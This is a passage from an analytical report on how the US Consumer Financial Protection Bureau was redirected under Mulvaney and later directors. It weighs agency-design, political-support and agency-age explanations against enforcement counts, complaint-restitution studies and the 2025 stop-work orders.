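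Because of uncertainty, the winners write detailed duties and protections into the law, even if these make the agency clumsier. They know they may lose the next election and that their opponents will then inherit the agency. The winners may also need votes from the losers, who use the resulting compromises to add features that slow the agency down. One of Moe's cases was the Consumer Product Safety Commission, on which Warren had modeled her proposal.

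The 2010 law has features of both kinds. The long list of things the director "shall" do looks like a precaution against future opponents. The council's power to set aside the Bureau's rules began as a proposal by Bob Corker, a Republican senator. Sitaraman records that Senator Dodd adopted a version of it. The concession gained Dodd little, since Corker said that including the Bureau kept Republicans from agreeing to the bill.

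But the law gives the director much more freedom than Moe's theory would predict. The drafters wanted an agency that could act quickly, and they accepted that it could also change direction quickly. Fixing the number of examiners or setting a minimum budget would have limited how much a hostile director could cut, but it would also have made it harder for a friendly director to respond to a new kind of loan.

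In *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), political scientist David Lewis treated insulating agencies from presidents as an attempt by Congress to lock policy preferences in place. Members of Congress want more insulation the further their views are from the president's, and they consider likely future presidents as well as the current one. In 2010 Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress, so they had little to fear from Obama. The director's five-year term and the limit on removal make more sense as protection against his successors. That protection could delay a hostile president, but it couldn't stop one from filling the post once it fell vacant.

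### McCoy's defense of the structure

In *Inside Job* (2019), law professor Patricia McCoy saw the Bureau's structure as its main safeguard and argued that opponents attacked it because Congress had designed it with special care to protect the Bureau's mission. The opponents tried legislation first, then the courts, and turned to the White House only after both had stalled. By Cuaresma's count, Republicans introduced well over 165 bills between 2011 and mid-2019 to abolish the Bureau, restructure it, put it under yearly appropriations or limit its powers. None of these bills eliminated the single director or the separate funding.

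McCoy expected Mulvaney's methods to severely harm consumers in the short term, but thought the Bureau's structure would probably outlast them. She thought it would survive only if the lawsuits over the Bureau's constitutionality did not cripple the agency, mortgage regulation stayed strong enough to prevent another crisis, and the Bureau's own leaders did not subvert the law so far that the structure gave way.

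McCoy and Cuaresma agree about most of the facts but differ over what would have happened with a different design. With an ordinary budget and a commission, the Bureau might have lost much of its money when Republicans took the House in 2011, leaving less for Mulvaney to redirect. It might also have kept enough Democratic commissioners in 2018 to hold its course. The single-director design protected the Bureau from Congress but gave it little protection from its own director, so each author has good evidence for half of the argument.

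Part of that design has been gone since 2020, when presidents gained the power to dismiss the director at will. The Supreme Court later upheld the separate funding, a decision that AIER's *Appropriations, Ambition, and the Madisonian Constitution* criticizes. The combination of at-will dismissal and separate funding gives the president more control over the Bureau than the drafters intended. The 2025 cuts are the hardest test so far of McCoy's third condition.

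Surviving is also easier for an agency than keeping the same direction. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, asked whether insulated agencies last longer than others, but an agency could last for decades and still change direction with each new head.

### Many consumers, few firms

By early 2017 the Bureau had won about $12 billion in refunds for 27 million consumers, according to a CreditCards.com article that Cuaresma cites. That is about $440 each, which gives a consumer little reason to pay for a lobbyist. Consumers also may not know which agency to thank, since the same article reported a poll in which few Americans had heard of the Bureau. But a bank that has just paid a $100 million fine knows who imposed it, and can spend a few million dollars to avoid another.

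According to the support explanation, this imbalance matters most after a law has passed. A crisis draws public attention and gives reformers a chance to pass the law. Voters then turn to other issues, while the firms still deal with the agency every week. When a president sympathetic to the firms takes office, they are ready with complaints, draft policies and candidates for the top posts, and few organized groups on the other side can hurt the president politically for listening to them.

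Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, described an early form of this in *Institutional Strangulation* (2010), while the 2010 reforms were still taking shape. He saw a contest between common interests, which were largely unorganized, and wealthy, well-organized minorities. He argued that opponents could wear a reform down without defeating it openly. Committees could stall it, existing agencies could defend their jurisdictions, and the party out of power could refuse to bargain. He also thought that assumptions about gender and about who counted as a financial expert kept some people from being heard. To him, consumer protection seemed especially vulnerable.

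In *Reforms at Risk*, Eric Patashnik (2008), another political scientist, asked what happens to reforms once they are law. The book covers reforms made for the general public without powerful groups behind them, according to *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008). Patashnik argued that lasting reforms break up the old arrangement of agencies, firms and committees and change the politics around it. Airline deregulation did this. Congress abolished the board that had set fares and routes, and new airlines grew up that would have lost badly if the old system had returned. But the 1986 tax reform, which closed many loopholes, left Congress free to open new ones, and lobbyists soon got them.

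The Bureau's creation broke up part of the old arrangement by taking consumer powers away from the banking agencies, but it did less to create businesses that needed the Bureau. Banks stood to gain because the Bureau would examine competitors that had never faced a federal examiner. But Sitaraman cites research by the law professor Arthur Wilmarth showing that some bankers would rather compete with unexamined firms than let the Bureau have its full powers.

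The financial industry lobbied far more than consumer groups did. According to Sitaraman, the five leading consumer groups had 20 lobbyists in Washington in 2012, and the five leading financial industry groups had 406. In the years after the law passed, consumer groups had 116 meetings with regulatory agencies, while the five largest commercial banks had 901. These figures cover financial reform in general, so they don't measure the pressure on the Bureau alone.

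The Bureau did have organized supporters, including the labor federation AFL-CIO, the retirees' group AARP and the civil rights group NAACP. Sitaraman also notes that it stayed popular, which was one reason its opponents talked about restructuring it. A bank lobbyist had admitted in 2009 that campaigning against consumer protection looked bad. Popularity probably protects the Bureau better against repeal than against redirection, because a decision to open fewer investigations is less likely to make the news than a vote to abolish it.

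The support explanation has two difficulties. The first is that the industry lost in 2010, even though the financial sector spent $481 million on lobbying and some 3,000 lobbyists worked against parts of the bill. The memory of the crisis may explain that loss, and it would have faded by 2017. The harder problem is explaining the timing, since lobbying was lopsided throughout Cordray's years and he still kept the Bureau on its course.

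Someone who favors the support explanation could reply that firms also influence who makes the appointment. The financial sector used to split its campaign contributions roughly evenly between the parties, but in 2012 almost 70 percent went to Republicans. Sitaraman treats the attack on the Bureau's structure as part of the same industry effort. A search of the congressional debates on the 2010 law found no member who called the structure unconstitutional. That argument came after the industry had lost the vote, and the Supreme Court accepted it in 2020. If Sitaraman is right, the director lost the removal protection partly because the Bureau's supporters were weaker than its opponents.

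The support explanation also implies that some of the Bureau's work should be harder to redirect. Service members have well-organized associations and supporters in both parties, and payday borrowers have neither. But Sitaraman reports that under Mulvaney the Bureau stopped using its examinations to protect service members from abusive lending, which counts against this explanation.

### A young agency

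Fewer writers on the Bureau explain its redirection by its age, though McCoy does call the Bureau "fledgling". The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe gave the best general statement of this explanation in *Social Structure and Organizations* (1965), which describes a "liability of newness". People in a new organization have to learn roles that nobody has held before. They work with strangers and must learn by trial and error whom to trust. The organization also lacks settled ties to the people it serves. Stinchcombe wanted to explain why new organizations fail more often than old ones, so applying his idea to a change of direction extends it somewhat.

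Career staff at an older agency know which practices have survived earlier changes of party, and they can tell a new head what went wrong the last time someone tried a particular cut. Courts, firms and members of Congress have come to expect the agency to do certain things and will object if it stops. Its reputation may also make it dangerous to attack. The usual example is the Food and Drug Administration, whose reviewer Frances Kelsey held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) traces much of the agency's later authority to such episodes. A president who guts it risks being blamed for the next bad drug.

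When Cordray left, the Bureau was a little over six years old and had never had another director, so its staff had never gone through a change of party at the top. On the Monday after he resigned, Leandra English and Mulvaney both came to work and emailed the staff as acting director. The confusion arose because each relied on a different statute, but an agency with a few past handovers might have had a precedent to settle it.

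The age explanation fits the 2025 cuts poorly. By then the Bureau was more than thirteen years old and had already passed from one party to the other and back. It had also grown from a few hundred employees to nearly 1,900, by the R Street Institute's figures. Yet the second redirection went much further than the first. Perhaps thirteen years is too short, or perhaps Vought tried to do far more than Mulvaney had. Anyone who defends the age explanation should be able to say roughly when an agency stops being young.

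Carpenter's earlier history, *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), also suggests that age alone does not make an agency independent. The Interior Department was older than the Agriculture Department, but Agriculture's officials won more independence because they had built a reputation and a network of supporters outside the government. If so, age helps mostly by giving an agency time to acquire allies, and the age explanation partly overlaps with the support explanation.

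### Taking away an agency's capacity

A president can also weaken the capacity an agency has built up over the years while leaving its legal duties in place, as *Structural Deregulation* (Freeman and Jacobs, 2021) described. Freeman and Jacobs named five things an agency needs: staff, leadership, resources, expertise and a reputation. A president can leave jobs empty, rely on temporary heads, move money elsewhere, ignore the experts, overload employees with busywork or disparage the agency in public. Each step may look minor, and the damage may become clear only when they add up.

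Freeman and Jacobs contrast structural deregulation with substantive deregulation, such as repealing a rule or changing which cases an agency pursues. To repeal a rule, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and defend the result in court, and a later administration can reverse the repeal through the same process. A hiring freeze requires none of these steps, and when examiners leave, the agency loses their knowledge of particular banks, which a new president can't restore by signing an order. Freeman and Jacobs accept that enforcement priorities will change somewhat between administrations. By their test, dropping a lawsuit against a payday lender was an ordinary policy change, while Mulvaney's long hiring freeze was closer to structural deregulation.

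They found little in existing law to stop it. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, exempts matters of "agency management or personnel" from its rulemaking requirements, and it generally does not cover the president. The Constitution requires the president to carry out the laws faithfully, but it isn't clear that a court could enforce that duty. Statutes on the civil service, acting officials and withheld funds leave room for workarounds. They concluded that Congress would have to push back, but were not optimistic that it would.

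Congress can use some of the same methods. Sitaraman recounts that between 2014 and 2017, while Cordray was still director, House Republicans sent the Bureau 90 letters of inquiry and 20 subpoenas, and its staff produced 170,000 pages of documents. Some of this was ordinary oversight, but it still took up time that employees could have spent on banks and lenders.

The 2025 cuts fit this account in most ways, except that they were not secret. Freeman and Jacobs expected structural deregulation to happen largely out of public view and beyond the reach of the courts. Trump and Vought spoke openly of closing the Bureau, and the employees' union used such statements in its lawsuit, so a quieter official might have met less resistance.

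Earlier presidents' treatment of agencies raises doubts about all three explanations. Richard Nixon weakened agencies by refusing to spend money Congress had approved for them, and Ronald Reagan did it partly by deliberately understaffing them. Both did so long before the Bureau existed, so an agency can be vulnerable without being new or sharing the Bureau's design. The Bureau may have been a more tempting target than most agencies without being easier to redirect.

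### What each explanation predicts

The Bureau's own history can't settle the matter, because in 2017 it had a single director, outmatched allies and a short past all at once. Agencies that share only one or two of those features are better evidence. The explanations lead to different expectations about them when a hostile president takes office:

| Explanation | A commission | An older agency | An agency with strong allies |
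|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Harder to redirect, until the president's appointees have a majority | As easy as a new one, if one person runs it | Allies can protest, but a single head still has all the power |
| Support | Little harder, if firms can press for friendly commissioners | Harder only if it has gained allies over the years | Harder to redirect, even with a single head |
| Age | Easy to redirect while it is new | Harder to redirect, even with a single head | Still easy to redirect while it is new |

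## What Mulvaney changed without changing the law

Mick Mulvaney ran the Bureau from November 25, 2017 to December 11, 2018. During that time, Congress passed no law changing the Bureau's structure or duties, although in May 2018 it canceled the Bureau's guidance on discrimination in car lending. Mulvaney made nearly all the other changes on his own authority. If the design explanation is right, he should have been able to change most of the Bureau's work this way, and a successor with other views should have been able to reverse the changes.

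### The first two months

On Monday, November 27, Mulvaney announced a 30-day freeze on hiring and on new rules and guidance. A week later he stopped staff from collecting consumers' personal data because he doubted the Bureau could keep it safe. That slowed examiners, who normally read customers' files. He lifted the data freeze at the end of May 2018, after outside testers found the Bureau's systems well secured. The hiring freeze lasted far longer than 30 days.

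Mulvaney redirected the Bureau with almost the same workforce that Cordray had left him. It had 1,633 employees in November 2017 and 1,594 the following May, according to S&P Global figures in *Pushing the Envelope* (2018), a critical report by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic staff. The division that examines firms and brings cases lost 27 of its 751 people, while the director's office grew from 34 to 39.

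In January 2018, Mulvaney sent the staff his email about "pushing the envelope", asked the Federal Reserve for zero dollars, and dropped a lawsuit against Golden Valley Lending and three related online lenders. Cordray's lawyers had sued in April 2017, alleging that the companies charged between 440 and 950 percent interest a year, hid those rates from borrowers and illegally collected debts in sixteen states. The companies belonged to a Native American tribe and argued that state interest limits did not apply to them.

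Mulvaney said that two state attorneys general had opposed the case and that he saw no reason why the Bureau should know better than they did. The Senate Banking Committee minority staff replied that the case also involved fourteen other states. Officials in Connecticut and New York had already told the lenders that their loans appeared to break state limits. Mulvaney deferred to the states selectively, but he didn't need anyone's agreement, because the director decides which lawsuits the Bureau pursues.

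### The payday lending rule

A rule was harder to get rid of, because the ordinary way to repeal one is slow. On October 5, 2017, after five years of work, Cordray had issued a rule requiring payday lenders to check whether a borrower could repay a loan and still cover basic living costs. Mulvaney announced in January 2018 that the Bureau would reconsider it, and he also looked for quicker ways to undo it.

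He urged Congress to cancel the rule under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets both houses strike down a recent rule by simple majority. According to the Senate staff, no agency head had ever publicly asked Congress to cancel one of the agency's own rules. Congress did not cancel this one. In April two trade groups for payday lenders sued the Bureau over the rule, and in May Mulvaney joined them in asking the judge to delay it until 455 days after the lawsuit ended. The judge refused in June but agreed in November to put the compliance date on hold. When Mulvaney left a month later, lenders did not yet have to obey the rule, but he had not repealed it.

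### A mission taken from the statute

Federal agencies must publish a strategic plan every few years. Cordray's staff finished a draft in October 2017, and Mulvaney replaced it on February 12, 2018 with a plan about half as long, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Introduces New Strategic Plan Under Acting Director Mulvaney*.

Under Cordray, the Bureau described itself as a "21st century agency" that helped consumer finance markets work by making rules more effective, enforcing them fairly and giving people more control over their economic lives. The mission in the CFPB's *Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection Strategic Plan FY 2018* (2018), issued under Mulvaney, is "to regulate the offering and provision of consumer financial products or services" and to help consumers make better informed decisions. Mulvaney's plan also changed the first goal from preventing financial harm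 to consumers, as it had been in the plan that had run since 2013, to making sure that all consumers have access to financial markets.

Mulvaney defended the new wording by saying he had copied it from the 2010 law, which he called "a touchstone with a fixed meaning". He promised to carry out the Bureau's statutory responsibilities "but go no further". The wording does come from the statute, but the statute gives the Bureau five objectives without ranking them. One is to protect people from abusive practices and discrimination, and another is to find and remove outdated regulations. Mulvaney placed the removal of regulations under his first goal, access, and protection from abuse under his second. Cordray could have reversed that order and been just as faithful to the text.

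Mulvaney also took the law literally on the agency's name. The 2010 law calls it the Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection, so he used that name throughout the plan and began replacing "CFPB" with it. Critics doubted that respect for the statute was his real reason. In the American Constitution Society's *What's in a Name?* (2018), the group's vice president for policy recalled that Mulvaney had once called the Bureau a "sick, sad" joke. The change would also have been expensive for the firms whose burdens he wanted to reduce, since they print the Bureau's name on notices and forms. His successor dropped the name change in her second week.

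Mulvaney's handling of the Bureau's offices and cases is better evidence that its mission had changed than the plan, which was only a statement of intent.

### Offices and the people who ran them

Under Cordray, the director was the Bureau's only political appointee. Mulvaney brought in twelve more, whom he could dismiss at will, and said he wanted to "marry" them to the career officials who ran each division. Those officials now shared decisions with his appointees. This did not require reorganizing the divisions.

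The best documented change concerns the Office of Fair Lending and Equal Opportunity, one of the four offices named in the 2010 law. On January 30, 2018, Mulvaney told the staff that he would move it into the director's office and take away its enforcement and supervision work. The Government Accountability Office's *Fair Lending* (2021) reports that 10 of the fair lending office's 38 positions stayed there and the other 28 went to the units that examine firms and bring cases.

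Before the move, eight to ten lawyers and a paralegal in the office had handled all of the Bureau's lending discrimination cases. Afterward their posts became general enforcement posts, and any enforcement lawyer might get a discrimination case. The office also lost its say in which lenders the Bureau examined, and its seat on the committee that recommends whether a violation should lead to an investigation. Mulvaney disbanded the office's data unit, which had looked for suspicious patterns in loan records. The office was left mostly with research, outreach and the yearly report to Congress.

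The Senate staff argued that this broke the law, because Congress had listed oversight and enforcement among the office's functions and a 2010 committee report had described the office as overseeing enforcement. The law's text supports Mulvaney, because the office has only the powers that the director delegates to it, and the power to delegate normally includes the power to withdraw what was delegated. Mulvaney kept the office and its name, both of which Congress had protected.

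He was equally careful, or equally lucky, with the rest:

- In May 2018 he folded the Office for Students and Young Consumers into the financial education office. The 2010 law doesn't name the student office, so he could merge it freely. The law does provide for an official who handles complaints about private student loans. Seth Frotman, who held that post, resigned in August and wrote to Mulvaney that the Bureau had "abandoned the very consumers" Congress had told it to protect.
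- In June he dismissed all 25 members of the Consumer Advisory Board, some of whom had complained publicly that he kept canceling their meetings. The law requires a board but doesn't protect anyone's seat on it. He appointed a smaller board later that year.
- In August news came out that the Bureau would stop routine examinations under the Military Lending Act, which limits interest on loans to service members to 36 percent. Mulvaney maintained that the Bureau had no authority to examine for violations of that law. Consumer groups disagreed, and the Bureau had been doing it for years.
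- He continued to send Congress the reports the law requires, but they were thinner. Cordray's last semiannual report had 27 pages on the problems consumers faced. Mulvaney's first had two, with another three on complaints, and it also asked Congress to put the Bureau under yearly appropriations and presidential control.

In each case Mulvaney could point to a provision he had obeyed, though his reading of the law on military lending was doubtful. GAO judged the fair lending move on other grounds, finding that the Bureau had made little use of employees' advice and had not checked the results. Its auditors thought the loss of specialists and data analysts may have contributed to a decline in fair lending enforcement in 2018. They based this partly on seven group interviews with examiners and lawyers, which were too few to represent the whole staff.

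### Cases and money under each director

By mid-June 2018, more than six months into the job, Mulvaney had produced two new enforcement orders, according to Credit Slips' *CFPB Enforcement Paralyzed* (2018). The Bureau had brought 200 public actions before he arrived.

Later counts agree that enforcement fell but differ on how much, because researchers count different things. Christopher Peterson, a law professor who had advised the Bureau under Cordray, counted every action it had announced publicly up to early 2019. His report for the Consumer Federation of America, *Dormant*, found 55 actions in 2015, the busiest year, and 11 in 2018, according to the Coalition on Human Needs' *New report documents the dismantling of consumer financial protection*. American Banker's *CFPB's Chopra rushes to finish enforcement actions before election* gives 57 for 2015 and the same 11 for 2018. Only part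 of this 80 percent drop happened under Mulvaney, since enforcement had already declined from its peak before he came.

Totten (2018), in *Proving That Mick Mulvaney Compromised CFPB Enforcement*, found that the Bureau resolved 2.75 cases a month in Cordray's last two years and 1.42 a month in Mulvaney's year. Mulvaney's figure leaves out two cases that he dismissed. Totten counted cases on the day they ended because most settlements become public only then, so the start date is often unknown. He counted related suits over one scheme as a single case.

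Among later directors, Kathy Kraninger filed 51 cases in her first 660 days, according to *Is the CFPB Still on the Beat?* (Cowie, 2021). The National Consumer Law Center (2024) credits Rohit Chopra with 75 new cases by early December 2024 and more than $6 billion in relief from those cases and older lawsuits. The table converts these totals to weekly rates and adds Peterson's rates, as reported by Common Dreams (2019) and Public Citizen's *Dormant*.

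| Head | Period | Cases a week | Relief a week | Counting rule and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordray | Whole term | 0.72 | $43 million | Public actions announced (Common Dreams, Public Citizen) |
| Mulvaney | Whole term | 0.20 | $6.4 million | Same |
| Kraninger | First three months | 0.38 | $925,000 | Same |
| Kraninger | December 2018 to September 2020 | 0.54 | Not counted | Cases filed (Cowie) |
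| Chopra | October 2021 to early December 2024 | 0.46 | About $37 million | Cases filed; relief includes older lawsuits (National Consumer Law Center) |

Peterson also counted cases by type in the Consumer Federation of America's *CFPB Law Enforcement Plummets Under Trump Administration* (2019). Cordray had announced 11 lending discrimination cases and 15 student loan cases, and his two successors had announced none of either by March 2019. This fits the changes to the fair lending and student offices. But Cordray had averaged fewer than two discrimination cases a year, so fifteen months without one is weaker evidence than it sounds.

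### Why the counts lag

An enforcement case comes at the end of a long process. A customer complains or an examiner notices something, lawyers ask the company for documents, and the two sides argue and often negotiate before anything becomes public. *What CFPB enforcement history reveals about future priorities* (Gailey and Simms, 2026) found that cases usually concern conduct from one and a half to six years before the Bureau files. A director's first year of cases therefore reflects a good deal of the previous director's work.

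Totten checked who had started the cases that ended under Mulvaney. Of the 17 that Mulvaney did not dismiss, 12 had clearly begun under Cordray. Press reports, and in one case Cordray himself, indicated that three more had. That leaves at most two cases that Mulvaney might have both opened and finished.

Investigations are a better guide to what a director wants, because opening one takes only a decision. They are confidential, but the law firm Mayer Brown's *Chopra's First Year* (2023) gives yearly totals that the Bureau released after a public records request. The Bureau's fiscal year starts in October.

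| Fiscal year | Investigations opened | Head |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 63 | Cordray |
| 2018 | 15 | Mulvaney, after about eight weeks of Cordray |
| 2019 | 20 | Mulvaney, then Kraninger |
| 2020 | 54 | Kraninger |
| 2021 | 64 | Kraninger, then Dave Uejio |
| 2022 | 25 | Chopra |

New investigations fell by about three-quarters during Mulvaney's year as acting director, a steeper drop than in the cases Totten counted. This is the strongest evidence that he changed the Bureau's work immediately, while the statute and most of the staff stayed in place.

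A single year's number can be misleading, as 2022 shows. Chopra wanted tougher enforcement than Kraninger, yet the Bureau opened fewer than half as many investigations in his first year as in her last full one. Gailey and Simms found that the Bureau tends to bring the fewest cases at the start of a new administration, whichever party is in charge. New leaders may want to review the work before adding to it. Some of the drop in 2018 was therefore probably a normal result of changing leaders, but Mulvaney had also said that he wanted fewer cases.

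### Why large settlements mislead

In 2018 the Bureau's fines and restitution came to $896 million, more than the year before. The Los Angeles Times' *CFPB celebrates record of consumer protection* (2019) pointed out that all but $61 million of it came from Wells Fargo and Citibank, in two cases that had begun under Cordray. Citibank refunded its credit card customers $335 million. Without that refund, the average of $6.4 million a week that Peterson found for Mulvaney would have been well under half a million dollars.

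The same thing happened under Chopra, who favored enforcement. The relief the Bureau ordered fell from nearly $5 billion in fiscal 2023 to $507 million in fiscal 2024, according to CU Times' *CFPB Annual Report Marks Sharp Pivot Away From Biden Administration* (2026). Chopra still favored enforcement in 2024, but two cases had made up most of the 2023 total, a $2 billion settlement with Wells Fargo and a judgment of about $2.7 billion against a group of credit repair companies. Kraninger had filed the credit repair case in 2019.

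Those companies were bankrupt by the time of the judgment. The official totals in the CFPB's *Enforcement by the numbers* (2022) count relief that the Bureau or a court ordered, even if the company never pays it. They also leave out relief that examiners obtain in confidence. This omission affects the dollar totals less than it affects estimates of how hard the Bureau was working. Supervision produced only $1.4 billion of the Bureau's $21 billion in relief by December 2024, according to the CFPB (2024), but a bank that fixes a fee after an examination appears in no public case count.

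### Who got money back after complaining

Cases and settlements don't show what happened to people who simply filed a complaint. Haendler and Heimer (2021), in *The Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance*, studied the complaints consumers sent to the Bureau from January 2014 to March 2020. About 5 percent ended with money for the customer, according to the Bureau's records of how companies closed them.

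The Bureau's public data include each customer's zip code but not income or race. The two economists therefore matched each zip code to census data for its county and sorted the complaints into fifths by household income and by share of Black residents. They then compared outcomes before and after Trump took office on January 20, 2017.

| Complaints from | Share ending in money, Obama years | Share ending in money, Trump years |
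|---|---|---|
| Areas with the highest incomes | 6.9% | 5.78% |
| Areas with the lowest incomes | 5.47% | 3.48% |
| Areas with the fewest Black residents | 6.41% | 5.54% |
| Areas with the most Black residents | 5.77% | 3.04% |

Complaint outcomes worsened for everyone after the change of president, but most for people in poorer areas and in areas with more Black residents. Their complaints were about as long and as readable as other people's, so bad writing does not seem to explain the gap. The decline appeared in eight of nine product categories, so companies did not become stingier only with the products that poorer people use.

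The share of complaints that ended in money for the consumer fell by about two percentage points starting in the quarter after the inauguration. Cordray still had most of a year to serve, so the drop began too early to be a result of Mulvaney's leadership. Haendler and Heimer think companies expected a friendlier Bureau and became less generous in advance. If so, a regulator can lose some of its influence before its new head arrives, and rules about who may lead it or how it is funded would not prevent that.

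Their evidence for this explanation is indirect. The income gap had already begun to widen during the 2016 campaign. When they compared complaints against the same company, the change in the gap was no longer statistically significant, so part of it may come from a change in which companies people complained about. The Bureau also revised its product categories in April 2017, close to the date of the drop, which is a reason for caution even though the economists matched the old categories to the new ones. County averages are also a crude measure of one person's income, and the public data don't include the size of any payment.

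The same two economists later obtained confidential data on nearly two million complaints. *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services* (Haendler and Heimer, 2025) estimates that the average successful complaint yielded $1,470. It found little sign that differences between companies decide who gets paid. Customers with more income and education did better because they more often asked for a refund outright, alleged fraud or sent supporting documents. In 2021 the economists had found no large difference in how often the two groups asked for refunds.

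The newer paper also complicates the case for a stricter Bureau. When the Bureau reviewed companies' answers and privately criticized the inadequate ones, the companies paid more, but better-off customers got most of the benefit. A return to active oversight would probably get consumers more money without closing the gap between rich and poor. The authors disclose that Heimer once worked for the Bureau as an unpaid contractor.

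### What Kraninger kept

Kraninger took over on December 11, 2018 and dropped the Bureau's new name almost immediately, but she kept most of Mulvaney's other changes. She completed the fair lending reorganization in January 2019. From February, the Bureau stopped reporting on its targets for fair lending examinations and cases, so outsiders could no longer easily tell whether the reorganization had done harm. She left the military lending examinations suspended and asked Congress to give the Bureau clear authority for them. In July 2020 she finished what Mulvaney had started with payday loans by repealing the requirement that lenders check whether borrowers could repay.

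Enforcement did recover under her. The Bureau filed 22 cases in 2019 and 48 in 2020, close to Cordray's best year. Cowie, a law professor who studied the cases up to September 2020, found that they tended to be smaller cases against nonbank companies, with less harm to consumers, lower refunds and lower penalties. He also found no public case about pandemic-related misconduct, although the Federal Trade Commission was already suing over false offers of relief. Cowie warned that the number of cases doesn't measure their quality, and that one huge refund can make the total look large even when many refunds are tiny.

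Kraninger's record fits the design explanation fairly well. She worked under the same president and the same statute as Mulvaney, but enforcement rose because she wanted more of it than he did.

### What came back after 2021

Kraninger resigned on January 20, 2021, at President Biden's request, and Biden made Uejio, a career official at the Bureau, acting director the same day. Eight days later, Uejio announced a new enforcement strategy that gave more attention to the pandemic and to poorer consumers. By May the Bureau was stepping up fair lending investigations, according to Venable's *CFPB Fair Lending Activities and Report to Congress* (2021). In June the Bureau said it did have the authority to examine lenders under the Military Lending Act and resumed the examinations. Chopra didn't arrive until October, so Uejio had reversed much of Mulvaney's work as acting director before the Senate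 confirmed a new director.

The head of the agency can make all of these changes with a memo, and the next head can reverse them the same way. No new rule is needed to set enforcement priorities, impose or lift a freeze, reword the mission statement or change which powers an office has. Mulvaney stopped the military lending examinations without a new rule, and Uejio did not need one to restart them.

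The payday rule, by contrast, took Cordray's staff five years to write, and Mulvaney and Kraninger took two and a half more to repeal its main part. The slow procedure kept the rule in place through Mulvaney's year, but it then protected the repeal, because Chopra would have had to go through it again to restore the requirement, and he never did. The guidance on car loans was even harder to restore because Congress had cancelled it under the Congressional Review Act, which bars an agency from issuing something substantially the same unless a new law allows it.

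Lost expertise was also slow to return. In May 2021, four months after Uejio took over, GAO reported that the fair lending office still had no enforcement or supervision duties. GAO recommended that the Bureau study the effects of the reorganization and set fair lending targets again, and the Bureau agreed to both. A new director could quickly return the cases to that office, but lawyers who had spent years on discrimination cases had become generalists or left. American Banker reported in 2024 that the Bureau was still adding enforcement lawyers and that hiring them took time.

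Chopra's numbers also make it hard to say when the Bureau had recovered. He filed 20 cases in 2022 and 29 in 2023, both fewer than Kraninger filed in 2020. The Bureau had opened 118 investigations in the two years before Chopra's first full year, so the investigations that Mulvaney never opened don't obviously explain the low counts. American Banker's *CFPB enforcement actions plummet under Chopra* suggested that there were fewer cases because there had been no large financial crisis, and that remote work may have limited oversight. The Revolving Door Project's *Corporate Crackdown Successes* (2024), from a group that favors strict regulation, blamed the industry's lawsuit over the Bureau's funding for delaying some cases. Mayer Brown thought that Chopra preferred to influence companies through guidance and public statements.

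That preference had a drawback. Guidance skips the long procedure for rules, so an agency can issue it quickly but can also withdraw it just as quickly. Vought's early steps after taking over in 2025 included withdrawing guidance documents and ending some settlements before their terms ran out.

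## Can a statute keep an agency working?

Mulvaney had redirected the Bureau while keeping almost all of its staff. In February 2025, officials of the second Trump administration stopped the Bureau's work and set out to dismiss most of its staff. The 2010 law still required the Bureau to answer complaints, supervise banks and run the offices named in the law. The employees' union sued within days to test whether anyone could enforce those requirements.

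### The stop-work orders

On February 3, 2025, acting director Scott Bessent ordered employees to stop enforcement work and court cases unless he approved them or the law required them. Vought replaced Bessent on February 7 and extended the order to examinations and investigations the next day. On Sunday, February 9, employees learned that the Washington headquarters would be closed all week. On Monday, Vought told them not to do any work and to write to Mark Paoletta, the new chief legal officer, if something seemed urgent. Unlike the first two orders, this one made no exception for work required by law.

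The fullest account of what followed is *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026), by the inspector general who audits both the Federal Reserve and the Bureau. It has gaps because Paoletta declined an interview, citing the lawsuit, and because the Bureau's contract records were so disorganized that staff had to rebuild them by hand from emails and spreadsheets. The inspector general also took no position on whether the cuts were legal.

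In the two weeks from February 9, employees recorded 115,726 hours of paid leave, the equivalent of about 1,447 people on leave full-time. The Bureau also dismissed all 182 of its probationary employees, most of them recent hires, and its employees on fixed-term appointments. It told the probationary employees in their dismissal letters that their "ability, knowledge and skills" did not fit its needs, but the inspector general found no performance problems in any of their records.

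The Bureau had 525 contracts with outside companies for services ranging from court reporting to cybersecurity. A procurement official recalled that representatives of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team then associated with Elon Musk, first told the Bureau to end all of them. On February 11, Paoletta ordered most of them canceled, including every contract for supervision, enforcement and consumer complaints. Staff had formally canceled 79 under that order before a deal with the union halted the cancellations, and the Bureau later revived 16 contracts because it needed them. By February 2026, companies had requested about $1.7 million for work they had already begun.

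### Which work came back first

The statute requires the Bureau to run a toll-free complaint number, which was out of service for one day. Officials told the call center's contractor on February 11 that they would end its contract, then changed their minds on February 12.

The complaint database, which the law also requires, took longer to restore. Its contractor received a termination notice too, and from February 11 to 27 the system did not pass consumers' complaints on to companies. According to a senior official, the complaint staff had been ordered not to work, so they did not notice the failure until they returned on March 3. About 16,400 complaints that needed sorting by hand had piled up.

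On March 2 Paoletta told employees, through the personnel office, that they should have been doing work "required by law" and did not need his permission. He did not define that work, so some divisions decided for themselves what it included. A senior official in the research and regulations division compared the division's work with the statute, concluded that nearly all of it was required, and wrote to Paoletta that the staff would resume publishing research unless told otherwise. Later that same day, Paoletta told the official to go ahead.

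Supervision is also a statutory duty, but the Bureau conducted no examinations between the stop-work orders and October 2025, and it scheduled its next new examinations for May 2026. The Federal Reserve OIG points out that the law doesn't require any particular number of examinations or investigations, so a year with few examinations might not break the law, whereas leaving the complaint line unanswered plainly would.

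The wording of the duties is probably only part of the explanation. Vought may have had little wish to stop the complaint service, because it is popular, software handles most complaints, and a forwarded complaint costs a bank much less than an examination does. Still, employees who could cite a specific duty got permission to work much sooner than those who could not.

### The evidence before Judge Jackson

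The union's case, *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought*, went to Judge Amy Berman Jackson in Washington. On February 14, with both sides' consent, she barred layoffs until she could hear evidence. After hearings in March, she issued a preliminary injunction, a court order that preserves the status quo until the court decides the case.

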